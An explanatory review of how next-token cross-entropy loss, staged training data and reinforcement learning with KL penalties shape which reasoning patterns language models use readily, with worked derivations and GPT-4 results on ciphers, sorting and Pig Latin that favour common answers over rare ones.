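# How training data and loss functions shape which reasoning patterns language models reproduce easily

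## How language models are trained, and what makes a reasoning pattern easy for them

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. These models solve mathematical problems, write software and answer questions, often writing out intermediate reasoning along the way. They use some kinds of reasoning more readily than others. For example, a model may combine numbers step by step towards a target without being told to, yet almost never work backwards from the target, even though it can do so after an instruction or a few examples. Two parts of the training process might explain this difference: the training data, which is the text the model learns from, and the loss function, which is the score that training lowers.

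### Predicting the next token

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Developers usually build the vocabulary of tokens by starting with single characters and repeatedly adding the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens as a new token, until the vocabulary reaches the chosen size (Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith, *Language Models*, 2023). Common words end up as one token and rare words as several.

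For any text so far, the model gives each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers, often billions of them. Training compares the probabilities with the token that actually came next, works out which small change to each parameter would lower the loss most steeply, makes the change and repeats. The standard loss is cross-entropy. For N predictions it is

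L = −(1/N) · Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the true token at position t and p is the probability that the model gave it. Take the sentence "Two plus two is four", with one token per word and invented probabilities:

| Text so far | True next token | Probability | −ln(probability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | plus | 0.20 | 1.609 |
| Two plus | two | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| Two plus two | is | 0.40 | 0.916 |
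| Two plus two is | four | 0.90 | 0.105 |

The four values add up to 3.324, so the loss is 0.831. A model that gave every true token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

Only the last prediction in this sentence requires arithmetic, but the formula gives it no extra weight. Raising the probability of "four" from 0.90 to 0.99 lowers the loss by 0.024. Raising "plus" from 0.20 to 0.30 lowers it by 0.101, although predicting "plus" is a matter of guessing what the writer was about to say. The formula also doesn't depend on whether the text is true. If the training text said "five", a high probability for "five" would lower the loss. Because the loss is an average over the whole training text, a kind of reasoning that fills one page in a million contributes about a millionth of the loss.

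In each row of the table, the model receives the true preceding words, even if it would have predicted different ones. This is called teacher forcing. In use, the model continues from its own output, including its mistakes, and *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes how errors can then cascade. Bachmann and Nagarajan, in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024), describe a subtler problem. When the model is given the first steps of a correct solution, a trivial rule may be enough to predict the later ones. Training can then reduce the loss on those later steps without the model learning the plan behind the solution, and the first step, where the plan matters, gets too little training signal.

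### The stages of training

Developers train a model in stages, and the leading companies seldom publish the data for any stage. The Allen Institute for AI, however, released the data and intermediate versions from every stage of training Olmo 3, its family of models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole process.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. Olmo 3's pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other material. The loss is the cross-entropy above, so a model lowers it by imitating this text well, in roughly the proportions in which the developers mixed it.

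Mid-training uses the same loss as pretraining but different text. Olmo 3's mid-training mixture held 100 billion tokens, under 2% of the pretraining amount, with a much larger share of mathematics, code, question-and-answer pairs and worked solutions. The learning rate, which sets the size of the parameter changes, usually falls towards zero during this stage, and according to *ReMiT* (2026) this can help consolidate what the model has learned. Some of the text is meant to teach particular ways of reasoning. The Olmo team had two OpenAI models write solutions that exercised seven abilities, including working backwards and returning to an earlier step after an error. In short trial runs, this material added about 14 points on a mathematics test and 14 and 20 points on two programming tests, compared with a baseline already rich in mathematics and code.

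The boundary between the two stages is partly a matter of convention. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that mid-training has no standard definition, and *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) describes experiments that mix mid-training data into pretraining or into reinforcement learning. A model that has finished pretraining and any mid-training is called a base model.

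Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token prediction on chosen pairs of prompts and responses. The loss usually covers only the response. For example, *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) lists OLMo 2 training settings in which cross-entropy applies only to the assistant's tokens. The model therefore lowers its loss by matching the example responses word for word, including their style of reasoning. Many developers, including the Olmo team, then use preference tuning, which makes the better of two responses more likely relative to the worse one.

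Reinforcement learning replaces the example text with the model's own responses to a set of problems. A program scores each response. A common rule gives a mathematical response 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if it is not, and *The Flexibility Trap* (2026) applies this rule to models that can generate text in any order. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method, samples several responses to one problem and compares each reward with the group's average, as *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) explains. If two of eight responses are correct, the average reward is 0.25, so training makes those two more likely and the other six less likely. A penalty on KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, keeps the model near its starting point.

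Under this scheme, all correct responses to a problem receive the same reward, regardless of the reasoning used to reach the answer. If all eight responses fail, they all score zero, and comparing them gives no direction for improvement. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) write in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* that reinforcement learning can only amplify behaviours that already appear in successful attempts. The behaviours that earlier training stages made likely therefore limit what this stage can strengthen.

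### Chain of thought and reasoning patterns

A chain of thought is the text a model writes between the question and its answer. Each token becomes input for the next prediction, so an intermediate result, once written down, is available to all later steps. The technique began in 2022 as a way of prompting, in which users gave the model worked examples or asked it to think step by step. Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers have trained models to produce such text by default. Researchers dispute whether the text reflects the computation that produces the answer, as Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* recounts.

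A reasoning pattern here means a recurring way of getting from a question to an answer. Gandhi and colleagues studied several using Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 25, 30, 3 and 4 to make 32. Working backwards (backward chaining) starts from the target. Since 32 is 8 × 4, the other three numbers must make 8, and 30 − 25 + 3 does. The same puzzle can also be approached by writing code, a different pattern in which the response contains a short program that tries every combination.

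A model can pick the more familiar of two options without intermediate reasoning steps. Asked which of two cities has more inhabitants, it can favour the name that occurs more often in its training text. The answer will often be right, because people write more about large cities, but the model does not compare populations. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) finds this habit early in the training of all four models it studies, before they shift to choosing by position in the question.

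### Five measures of ease

"Easy" can mean several things when said of a reasoning pattern, and studies of the subject do not all measure the same one.

The most direct measure of how easily a model reproduces a reasoning pattern is how often it uses the pattern unprompted. In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 label the reasoning of 15 models on 30 problems, on a scale from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present), adjusted for length. Forward chaining, which reasons from the known facts towards the goal, scored 1.69. Backward chaining, which starts from the goal, scored 0.46, and backtracking, which revises an earlier step, scored 0.30. People who solved the same problems aloud scored 1.11, 0.35 and 0.22. Because people's scores follow the same order, the models' preference may come partly from the problems, which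 perhaps seldom require working backwards. Differences between models on the same task are better evidence of the models' own preferences. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B reasons through some logic puzzles in code, while a Llama model almost never does.

Accuracy on a single attempt, or pass@1, measures how reliably the model succeeds. A low score may mean that the model executes a reasoning pattern badly or that it rarely starts it. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) shows how large the second effect can be. Fixing the first tokens of the response, with "Okay" as the opening word, raised the accuracy of the base model Olmo-3-7B from 42% to 78% on 500 mathematics problems, without any change to its parameters.

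A third indication is the gap between pass@1 and pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k responses is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, found that OpenAI's early programming model Codex solved 28.8% of their problems with one sample and 70.2% with a hundred. To estimate pass@k they drew n responses per problem, with n at least k, counted the c correct ones and averaged

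1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

over the problems, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of possible k-response draws that contain no correct answer. A wide gap means that a successful route exists but is not the usual one. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, treats pass@1 as reliability and pass@k as coverage, and warns that training can raise the former while lowering the latter. Coverage flatters a model where guessing works, though. On a question with four options, random choice almost always hits the right one within 64 attempts.

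When two reasoning patterns reach the same answer, the one that uses fewer tokens is easier by one measure. But length alone does not produce the reasoning. Gandhi and colleagues first trained a small Llama model on long chains of meaningless placeholder text. After reinforcement learning, it scored roughly 30–35% on Countdown, about the same as without the initial training.

Finally, a pattern's ease can be measured by the number of training examples a model needs to learn it. For large models, researchers can often count only the total training tokens. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, a model with 13 billion parameters began to compare entities correctly after about 1 trillion tokens, and one with 32 billion after about 400 billion. Models with 1 and 7 billion parameters never did. The review *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026)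 adds that the value of training data depends on the model's current state of training, so a count of examples is hard to interpret without knowing that state.

### When the measures disagree

Suppose a model works backwards in 2% of its responses to a set of puzzles and gets 95% of those right. It works forwards in the other 98% and gets 30% of those right. Working backwards is much harder for the model than working forwards if difficulty is measured by how often it uses each pattern, but much easier if difficulty is measured by accuracy when the pattern is used. Overall pass@1 is 0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.30, or 31.3%, which is only 1.3 percentage points above the accuracy of the forward responses alone.

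For puzzles that working forwards never solves, one response succeeds with probability 0.02 × 0.95 = 1.9%, assuming that the 2% and the 95% still hold. If each try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, the formula that *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) uses for single questions. For 64 tries this is about 71%, so a model that looks incapable of these puzzles on pass@1 solves most of them on pass@64. Reinforcement learning with groups of eight responses would find at least one success in about 14% of groups, which may be enough to make the rare pattern common.

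The method that uses fewer tokens per attempt can use more per correct answer. If a forward attempt takes 150 tokens and a backward one takes 400, then on the full set of puzzles, working forwards takes 150/0.30 = 500 tokens per correct answer and working backwards takes 400/0.95, or about 421.

The 95% figure may overstate how much working backwards would help on every puzzle, because the model may use the method only on puzzles that suit it. Researchers could test this by requiring the method on all puzzles and measuring accuracy. Li and colleagues did something similar when they gave models an outline of how successful reasoning tends to proceed on each type of problem. The strongest models gained 9.7 percentage points on loosely defined problems, but weaker models lost accuracy, so their rare use of a pattern was not a sign of unused ability.

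### Data, objective or architecture

A pattern may be hard for a model because the training text rarely contains it, because the objective (the loss or reward) gives little credit for it, or because the architecture (the network's design, including its size) cannot carry it out well. These causes are easy to confuse because all three can contribute to one result. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, counted the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29. A weakness in the architecture might explain why the model miscounts at all, but it doesn't easily explain why the model does so much worse on 29 than on 30. Data and objective probably both contribute to that difference, because "30" is more common in text and training to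 predict text favours common continuations, even when the question determines the answer. The experiment cannot confirm this, because it tests one finished model without varying the data, objective or architecture.

Researchers isolate the effect of training data by changing the text while keeping the objective and architecture fixed. Ettinger and colleagues compared two mid-training mixtures, one weighted towards mathematics, code and worked reasoning and the other towards general questions. The model trained on the first scored 60.8 on a set of mathematics tests, and the model trained on the second scored 27.5. To isolate the effect of the objective, researchers keep the text fixed and change the loss, or show by argument that more text would not help. Bachmann and Nagarajan do the latter, arguing that under teacher forcing a shortcut fits the later steps of a solution even with unlimited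 training data. To isolate the effect of architecture, researchers compare models of different design or size trained on the same data with the same loss.

Training is easiest to control with small models and artificial tasks. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) builds its problems from explicit elementary operations in order to set what each training stage contains and measure what each contributes. Such problems are unlike ordinary text, and the results may not carry over to large models.

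Comparing released models doesn't isolate the effect of training data. After reinforcement learning, Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60% on Countdown and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%, but the two models differ in design and training recipe as well as data. To test the effect of data alone, Gandhi and colleagues continued pretraining the Llama model on mathematical text filtered to contain more checking, backtracking and similar patterns. The same reinforcement learning then brought it level with Qwen, so the data is the most likely source of this gap.

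## What the mathematics of the loss predicts

Some consequences of training follow from the formula for the loss alone. The formula determines which probabilities would be best and how much each error adds to the loss. Predicting the order in which a model learns, or whether a given network can represent the best probabilities, requires further assumptions.

### Errors count in proportion to frequency

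Take one context, such as the end of a question. Let d(x) be the share of cases in which the data continue with x, and m(x) the probability that the model gives to x. The expected cross-entropy splits into two parts:

−Σ d(x) ln m(x) = −Σ d(x) ln d(x) + Σ d(x) ln [d(x)/m(x)]

The term −Σ d(x) ln d(x) is the entropy of the data, the unpredictability that remains even for a perfect model. The other term is the KL divergence from the data to the model, which is zero when m equals d and positive otherwise. Training can lower only the KL divergence, so the loss is lowest when the model produces each continuation exactly as often as it occurs in the data.

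Suppose that written solutions to some kind of problem use method A 95% of the time and method B 5% of the time. The entropy is 0.199 nats (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms). A model that gives B only 1% has a cross-entropy of

−0.95 ln 0.99 − 0.05 ln 0.01 = 0.240 nats

Underrating B by a factor of five therefore adds about 0.041 nats to the loss at that choice. The resulting increase in the average loss is proportional to how often the choice comes up.

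The same weighting applies to how well the model carries out a method. Over a whole text, the loss adds up the KL divergence in every context, weighted by how often that context occurs. Contexts partway through method B occur only in the 5% of solutions that use it. If the two methods take the same number of tokens, an error in the middle of B counts one nineteenth as much as an equally large error in the middle of A. Training that stops early, or a network with too little capacity, can leave errors in B uncorrected.

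However, the formula does not predict that B will disappear. Lowering B's probability to 0.1% would raise the loss by 0.148 nats, and lowering it to zero would make the loss infinite. With enough data and capacity, the model should use B in 5% of its responses if it samples from its probabilities. If it always takes the most probable option, it will never use B. A method's share also depends on context. It may be 5% overall but 90% after a particular opening phrase, which may be why fixing the first word of a response can change a model's accuracy so much.

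### Why probable answers have an advantage

Many tasks have exactly one right answer, however unusual it looks as text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, argue that a next-token predictor will favour probable answers even on these tasks. By Bayes' rule,

P(answer | question) ∝ P(question | answer) × P(answer)

P(question | answer) measures how well the question fits the answer. P(answer), the output probability, is how likely the answer is as a piece of text, regardless of the question.

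One example is a cipher that shifts every letter thirteen places along the alphabet. Only one sentence matches a given coded message, so the fit of every other sentence is zero and output probability should make no difference. But a trained network seldom estimates the fit perfectly or gives any text a probability of exactly zero. Wrong sentences therefore keep some probability, and more common ones keep more.

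For two candidate answers, the final odds are the odds before the question multiplied by the strength of the evidence in the question. Suppose the correct answer is 1,000 times rarer as text than a wrong one. If the model extracts evidence of 100 to 1 for the correct answer, the odds are 100/1,000, or 1 to 10, and the correct answer gets about 9% of the probability. Evidence of 10,000 to 1 gives odds of 10 to 1, or about 91%. A model that always outputs its most probable answer would be wrong every time in the first case and right every time in the second, so a modest difference in evidence can look like the presence or absence of an ability.

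McCoy and colleagues use this calculation to describe the problem that models are trained to solve, and they expect models' behaviour to resemble the solution. They do not claim that models carry out the calculation internally. Ku and colleagues add that comparing a system with ideal Bayesian inference is useful even if the system only roughly approximates it, because the departures from the ideal show what needs another explanation.

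Task frequency should also matter, because a model sees more examples of a common task and neural networks generally do better with more examples. Rare wording in the question can lower accuracy too, but McCoy and colleagues expect a smaller effect than for rare answers, because output probability matters whenever the model is uncertain, while input probability matters only when the task depends on experience with those particular words. The researchers tested these predictions on eleven tasks with two OpenAI models.

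These odds may also explain why longer working helps. If each line of working independently multiplied the odds in favor of the correct answer by 10, that answer's probability would be 9% after two lines, 50% after three and 91% after four. Working can also break an improbable answer into more probable pieces. For example, decoding letter by letter replaces one choice between whole sentences with many choices between single letters, whose frequencies usually differ by less.

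Mistakes limit this gain. Suppose the working points to the correct answer 99% of the time when that answer is right, and 1% of the time when the rival is right. The evidence from the working is then 99 to 1 regardless of its length, and the probability of the correct answer is back at about 9%. Each intermediate result is also text with its own output probability. Longer working should therefore narrow the gap between common and rare answers without always closing it. This is consistent with McCoy and colleagues, who claim only that rare answers are harder for models, not that they are impossible.

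### Simple statistics come first

Two models can reach the same loss after learning things in different orders. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, studied this order in image classifiers trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training procedure. They began with a case they could analyse mathematically, a single artificial neuron that separates two classes. The neuron's weights first line up with the difference between the class averages, then adjust to the covariances (how the inputs vary together), and only later to finer features of the distribution.

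The experiment used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Refinetti and colleagues trained one network on the photographs and, from the same starting parameters, trained others on three artificial imitations of them. The crudest imitation preserved only the averages and covariances of each class. For about 50 steps, the network trained on it classified real photographs as accurately as the network trained on the real ones. With the two more faithful imitations, the two networks' accuracy matched for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps.

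Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, offer a reason for this order and extend the idea to text. They expand the expected loss around the average input μ. With a single input x, the expansion is

E[L(x)] = L(μ) + L″(μ)/2! · E[(x − μ)²] + L‴(μ)/3! · E[(x − μ)³] + …

Each term multiplies a derivative of the loss by a statistic of the data, starting with the variance. When inputs lie between 0 and 1, these statistics don't grow from term to term, while the denominators grow quickly (2, 6, 24, 120). Unless the derivatives are very large, the later terms contribute almost nothing at the start of training. The later terms can become important as training changes the derivatives, and Belrose and colleagues suppose that this happens roughly in order.

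For text, they prove that the corresponding statistics are n-gram frequencies, or how often particular sequences of n tokens occur. A model should therefore learn the frequencies of single tokens first, then pairs, then triples. They tested this on Pythia, a family of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and publicly available copies saved at many points in training. They generated one set of artificial text that matched Pythia's training data only in single-token frequencies, and another that also matched its pair frequencies. The models' loss reached its first low point on the single-token text before it did on the pair text, both between steps 64 and 256. The loss then rose until about step 1,024 and fell again, apparently because the models had begun to infer the artificial text's statistics from the text itself.

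In *Position*, an essay on why researchers should study the training process, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) report that later work finds the same sequence across model sizes and architectures. But they raise the possibility that this may happen because training favours frequent patterns, and frequent patterns in natural data happen to be simple. The two explanations predict different results for patterns that are complex but common, or simple but rare.

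These results apply only loosely to reasoning. The expansion is a heuristic argument, and Refinetti and colleagues state their general claim as a conjecture about classification. The text experiments cover runs of at most four tokens, while a reasoning pattern can span hundreds. Either explanation would predict the habit of choosing the more familiar city before learning to compare populations, so that habit doesn't help decide between them.

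### Plausible text and correct conclusions

Simple patterns can produce correct answers without any check that the answers are correct. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, a paper on how researchers test base models, give the example of the premises "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner" and "Ann had lunch". A model can reach the valid conclusion, that Sam made dinner, with two mechanisms that earlier research found in language models. One picks the name that the text has not repeated, and the other copies the words that followed this name before. If the second premise is instead "Sam made dinner", the same mechanisms produce the conclusion that Ann had lunch, which is a fallacy because Sam may have made dinner for some other reason.

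Chan and colleagues wrote 7,600 prompts of the valid form and 7,600 matching prompts of the invalid form, and gave them to 13 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Most models completed most prompts of both forms exactly as the copying rule predicts. The exceptions tended to change the tense of a verb or mix up the two activities, and had not learned to avoid the fallacy.

Chan and colleagues argue from this that valid conclusions are by-products in base models, which are trained to produce likely continuations rather than correct ones. They compare a base model to a system that classifies tumours. Such a system might also predict a patient's gender to some degree, but its mistakes about gender would tell us little about a system designed to predict gender. Better training text doesn't remove the problem, in their view, because good textbooks print wrong answers to explain them.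 A base model that continues "Answer:" with a wrong option and a note on why it is wrong may be predicting such a textbook well.

The strongest reply is that accurate prediction often requires the correct answer. Ku and colleagues point out that a model has to make implicit inferences about the events a text describes to predict the text well. Where the data follow a derivation with its valid conclusion, a model that ignores validity gives that conclusion too little probability. Its KL divergence from the data, and therefore its loss, is higher than that of a model that tracks validity, so valid reasoning is a way to lower the loss. The experiment shows that base models copy on one short template with invented sentences, where copying is a good guess, but it doesn't show that they complete proofs or programs by copying.

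Whether a plausible continuation is also correct depends partly on the dataset. Chan and colleagues accept that in supervised fine-tuning, which uses the same loss on responses that developers choose, the plausible continuation is meant to be the correct one. Correctness becomes part of the objective itself only when developers reward it, as in reinforcement learning. But Chan and colleagues' warning about measurement still holds. A wrong answer from a base model may mean that it cannot solve the problem, or that it was continuing a kind of text in which a wrong answer is plausible.

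### What a reward does to a rare method

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has an exact optimum. Let b(y) be the base model's probability for response y, q(y) the trained model's probability and r(y) the reward. The trained model should maximise

Σ q(y) r(y) − β · Σ q(y) ln [q(y)/b(y)]

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The probabilities must add up to 1, which brings in a constant λ (a Lagrange multiplier). Setting the derivative with respect to each q(y) to zero gives

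r(y) − β · (ln [q(y)/b(y)] + 1) + λ = 0

and solving for q(y) gives

q(y) = b(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The optimum is the base model's probability times an exponential bonus for reward. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) contains this derivation. The formula is older than language models, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to control theory in 2007.

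In the earlier example of two methods, the base model uses A in 95% of responses and B in 5%. A is correct 50% of the time and B 90%, and β is 0.1. The formula's prediction depends on what training can change.

Suppose first that training can adjust the probability of every response separately. It multiplies the probability of each correct response relative to each incorrect one by exp(10), or about 22,000, so nearly all incorrect responses disappear. The correct ones keep their original proportions relative to one another. Among 100 base responses, A supplies 47.5 correct ones and B supplies 4.5, so B's share rises only to 4.5/52, or about 8.7%. Switching to B would barely improve accuracy, because A's responses are now almost all correct.

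Suppose training can change only the choice of method, while each method keeps its accuracy. The average rewards are 0.5 and 0.9, so the odds in favour of B grow by a factor of exp(0.4/0.1), about 55, from 1 to 19 to nearly 3 to 1. The model then uses B in about 74% of responses, and overall accuracy rises from 52% to about 80%.

| β | B's share if training can adjust every response | B's share if training can change only the method |
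|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7% | 7.3% |
| 0.2 | 8.6% | 28% |
| 0.1 | 8.7% | 74% |
| 0.05 | 8.7% | 99% |

Both assumptions are extremes. Adjusting every response separately would require a model to distinguish a correct solution from one that differs only by a mistake in the last line, and changing only the method would require it to learn nothing about carrying the methods out. Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, treat reasoning as a choice of pattern followed by an answer, and prove that in this simplified setting training can converge on the pattern with the highest success rate. In their experiments on number puzzles, long sums and difficult mathematics, models also moved towards the more successful patterns. Success within a pattern sometimes stayed nearly constant, most clearly on the puzzles. This is closer to the 74% case,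 but models may also have improved within patterns in other cases.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) explains why real training may not preserve the original proportions of correct responses. All responses depend on the same parameters, so training cannot adjust each one separately and is limited to distributions the network can represent. In a toy example with three correct responses and two incorrect ones, one such distribution is 93% correct and keeps the three correct responses in nearly their original proportions. Another is 98% correct but puts 88% of its probability on a single response. By the formula above, the concentrated distribution scores higher once β falls below about 0.064. Without any penalty, a model that always gives the same correct response scores as well as one that gives a variety of correct responses.

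The penalty also protects rare methods much less than the pretraining loss does, because it averages over the model's own responses instead of over the data. Removing B would make the pretraining loss infinite, but the penalty would be ln(1/0.95), or 0.051 nats, which at β = 0.1 subtracts only 0.005 from the reward. If B were correct 20% of the time instead of 90%, and training could change only the method, B's share would fall from 5% to about 0.3%. *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects* (Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni, 2026) describes supervised fine-tuning as "mode covering" and reinforcement learning as "mode seeking" for this reason.

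The formula also shows that what a reward can achieve is tightly limited by how often the base model already uses a method. Suppose that one method always succeeds and everything else always fails, with β = 0.1. If the base model uses the method once in 1,000 responses, its share at the optimum is about 96%, but if the base model uses it once in a million, the share is only about 2%. Even 2% is optimistic, because 100,000 groups of eight responses sampled during training would contain the method less than once on average.

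### Why balanced pretraining data may help later training

Javanmard and colleagues study whether training can reach an optimum, using a model simple enough to analyse exactly. The model is a transformer (the standard architecture for language models) with a single, simplified layer. It reads pairs of inputs and outputs that follow a hidden linear rule and must output the rule's weights. It answers immediately during pretraining, but in later training it writes several intermediate estimates, each ideally better than the last.

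Pretraining tunes the model's correction step to the variation in the pretraining inputs. Suppose those inputs had a variance of 0.1 along some direction, and the new task adds a variance of 1. With many input-output pairs, each step multiplies the error in that direction by about 1/0.1, or 10, so three steps make it about 1,000 times larger. If the pretraining variance had been 2, each step would halve the error, and three steps would cut it to an eighth.

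This ratio affects training that scores only the final answer much more than training on worked steps. When errors grow at each step, the loss becomes extremely sensitive to small parameter changes, so training must use tiny updates and is slow. Javanmard and colleagues conclude that balanced pretraining data create latent abilities that later training can bring out. They find that a small set of hard worked examples best fills a gap in pretraining, while training on final answers works best with large amounts of data on tasks the model has partly learned.

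The result may bear on reasoning patterns but doesn't cover them directly. "Balanced" means that the inputs vary in every direction, not that the text contains as much working backwards as working forwards. The analysis also replaces reinforcement learning with ordinary regression on the final answer, so the model never samples responses or earns rewards. Javanmard and colleagues confirmed the main trends in a network with 9.5 million parameters, but only on the same linear task.

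### Testable predictions

- On tasks with one right answer, models should do better when that answer is common as text. Longer working should shrink the difference.
- Models should do better on the common version of a task than on an equally complex rare version.
- With the loss and architecture fixed, a larger share of a reasoning pattern in the training text should lead to more unprompted use of it, especially in contexts like those where the text uses it.
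- Habits that need only word frequencies or short phrases should appear earlier in training than patterns that depend on distant parts of the text. If frequency is the real cause, a complex pattern should come first when the data make it common enough.
- Rewards for correct answers should shift a model towards its more successful methods. A large shift with steady accuracy within each method would mean that training mainly changes the choice of method. A small shift with rising accuracy would mean that it mainly improves how the model carries the methods out.
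- A pattern that is almost absent from the base model's responses should stay rare after reinforcement learning, unless developers first add examples of it.

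## Tests of finished models on common and rare versions of the same task

Researchers can check some of these predictions by giving a finished model two versions of one task. Both versions require the same steps, but one version, or its answer, is far more common in text. Someone who knows the steps should do about equally well on both. If a model does much better on the common version, the steps can't explain the gap, and frequency is a likely cause. These tests don't require access to a model's parameters or training data, so they work even on commercial models whose developers publish neither.

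### Probable and improbable answers

McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI's leading models in 2023, on eleven tasks, including decoding ciphers, reversing lists of words, sorting, counting and simple arithmetic. Nearly all the tasks have a short procedure that works for any input. To vary the probability of the correct answer, the researchers took 100 sentences from a news service and used a smaller language model to replace some words with unlikely but grammatical ones. They then shuffled the words to make a third, even less probable set. A sentence about building a bridge became one about dogs climbing a jungle, and then nonsense. The models had to recover each sentence from a coded, reversed or otherwise altered form.

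| Task given to GPT-4 | Accuracy, probable answers | Accuracy, improbable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing the order of words | 97% | 53% |
| Translating Pig Latin into English | 83% | 28% |
| Swapping each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |
| Joining the first letters of seven words | 76% | 67% |

Pig Latin is a code that moves the opening consonants of each word to the end and adds "ay", so "frog" becomes "ogfray". In the last row, the answers were single words, either common ones such as "stopped" or rare ones such as "gamelin". With 100 sentences in a set, chance alone moves a score near 50% by about five points, which is small compared with most of these gaps. The article-swapping result is harder to interpret than the others because the question and answer share most of their words, so an improbable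 answer comes with an improbable question. McCoy and colleagues needed extra experiments to conclude that the answer's probability was likely the main cause of the gap.

The wrong answers are stronger evidence than the scores, because the Bayesian argument predicts which mistakes a model should make. McCoy and colleagues took ordinary sentences, changed one word in each to an unlikely word with similar spelling, and encoded the result. In one sentence, people's names were "chanted" for security reasons, and GPT-4 decoded the word as "changed". Both models produced the ordinary sentence more often than the correct one. If the odd sentences had only confused the models, they would have made many different errors.

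Word frequency does not explain every error. When decoding one message, GPT-4 turned "decision" into the much less common "decryption". The prompt had described a cipher, so words from the instructions apparently influenced the answer.

The probability of the question mattered less, as McCoy and colleagues had expected. GPT-4 encoded probable sentences correctly 21% of the time and improbable ones 11% of the time, but on most tasks the effect was small or absent. The clear exception was recalling the birthdays of public figures, which the model must have learned in training because a date can't be worked out from a name.

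### Common and rare tasks

The shift cipher also allows a comparison between tasks. Decoding "Jryy" with a shift of 13 involves numbering the alphabet from 1 to 26 and subtracting 13 from each letter's number. J is 10, which gives −3, and adding 26 gives 23, or W. R is 18, which gives 5, or E. Y is 25, which gives 12, or L, so the word is "Well". With a shift of 12, "Well" is encoded as "Iqxx". I is 9, and subtracting 12 gives −3, which again becomes W.

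Decoding text whose letters have been shifted 13 places along the alphabet is as hard as decoding a shift of 12, but a shift of 13 appears over 100 times as often in internet text because people on online forums use it to hide spoilers. GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence about something not being exactly planned from the beginning when it was encoded with a shift of 13. When the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, GPT-4 answered, "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." Across all 25 shifts, it decoded at least half of the sentences for shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common in text, and under 3% for every other shift. It scored 82% on a shift of 1 and 76% on a shift of 3, but 2% on a shift of 2.

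Its wrong answers on rare shifts often had little to do with the message. With a shift of 10, they differed from the correct sentence by an average of 68 single-character changes, and some were famous quotations. The average for a shift of 13 was about three. The Bayesian account predicts unrelated answers when the model extracts almost no evidence from the question.

Arithmetic gave a similar result. McCoy and colleagues compared 9/5x + 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, with 7/5x + 31, which has no special use. GPT-4 scored 33% on the common function and 0% on the rare one. For an input of 328, for example, it correctly answered 622.4 for the common function but gave 457.6 instead of 490.2 for the rare one. GPT-4 may have done better on the common function because its outputs were more familiar numbers. To test this, the researchers chose inputs for each function that made both give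 the same outputs. GPT-4 then scored 44% on the common function and 0% on the rare one.

| GPT-4's task | Common version | Rare version |
|---|---|---|
| Forming acronyms | First letters: 76% | Second letters: 3% |
| Encoding words with a fixed ending | Pig Latin, "-ay": 39% | Invented code, "-uv": 13% |
| Applying a linear function | 9/5x + 32: 33% | 7/5x + 31: 0% |
| Sorting words | Alphabetical order: 80% | Reverse alphabetical order: 32% |

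Sorting tasks can show whether reverse order is harder in itself. In C4, a large public collection of web text, McCoy and colleagues counted 95,942 mentions of alphabetical order and 629 of reverse alphabetical order. For numbers, ascending and descending order are about equally common, with 21,562 and 31,378 mentions. GPT-4 sorted numbers correctly 82% of the time in ascending order and 80% in descending order, so reversing an order is not difficult in itself, at least for numbers.

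Pig Latin also has several versions that differ only in the ending they add to words that begin with a vowel. In another public text collection, the researchers found 68 cases that added "way", 46 "ay", 26 "yay" and 8 "hay". GPT-4 encoded sentences more accurately in the more common versions, with accuracy rising from 23% to 42%, although a one-letter difference in the ending is unlikely to make the procedure much harder.

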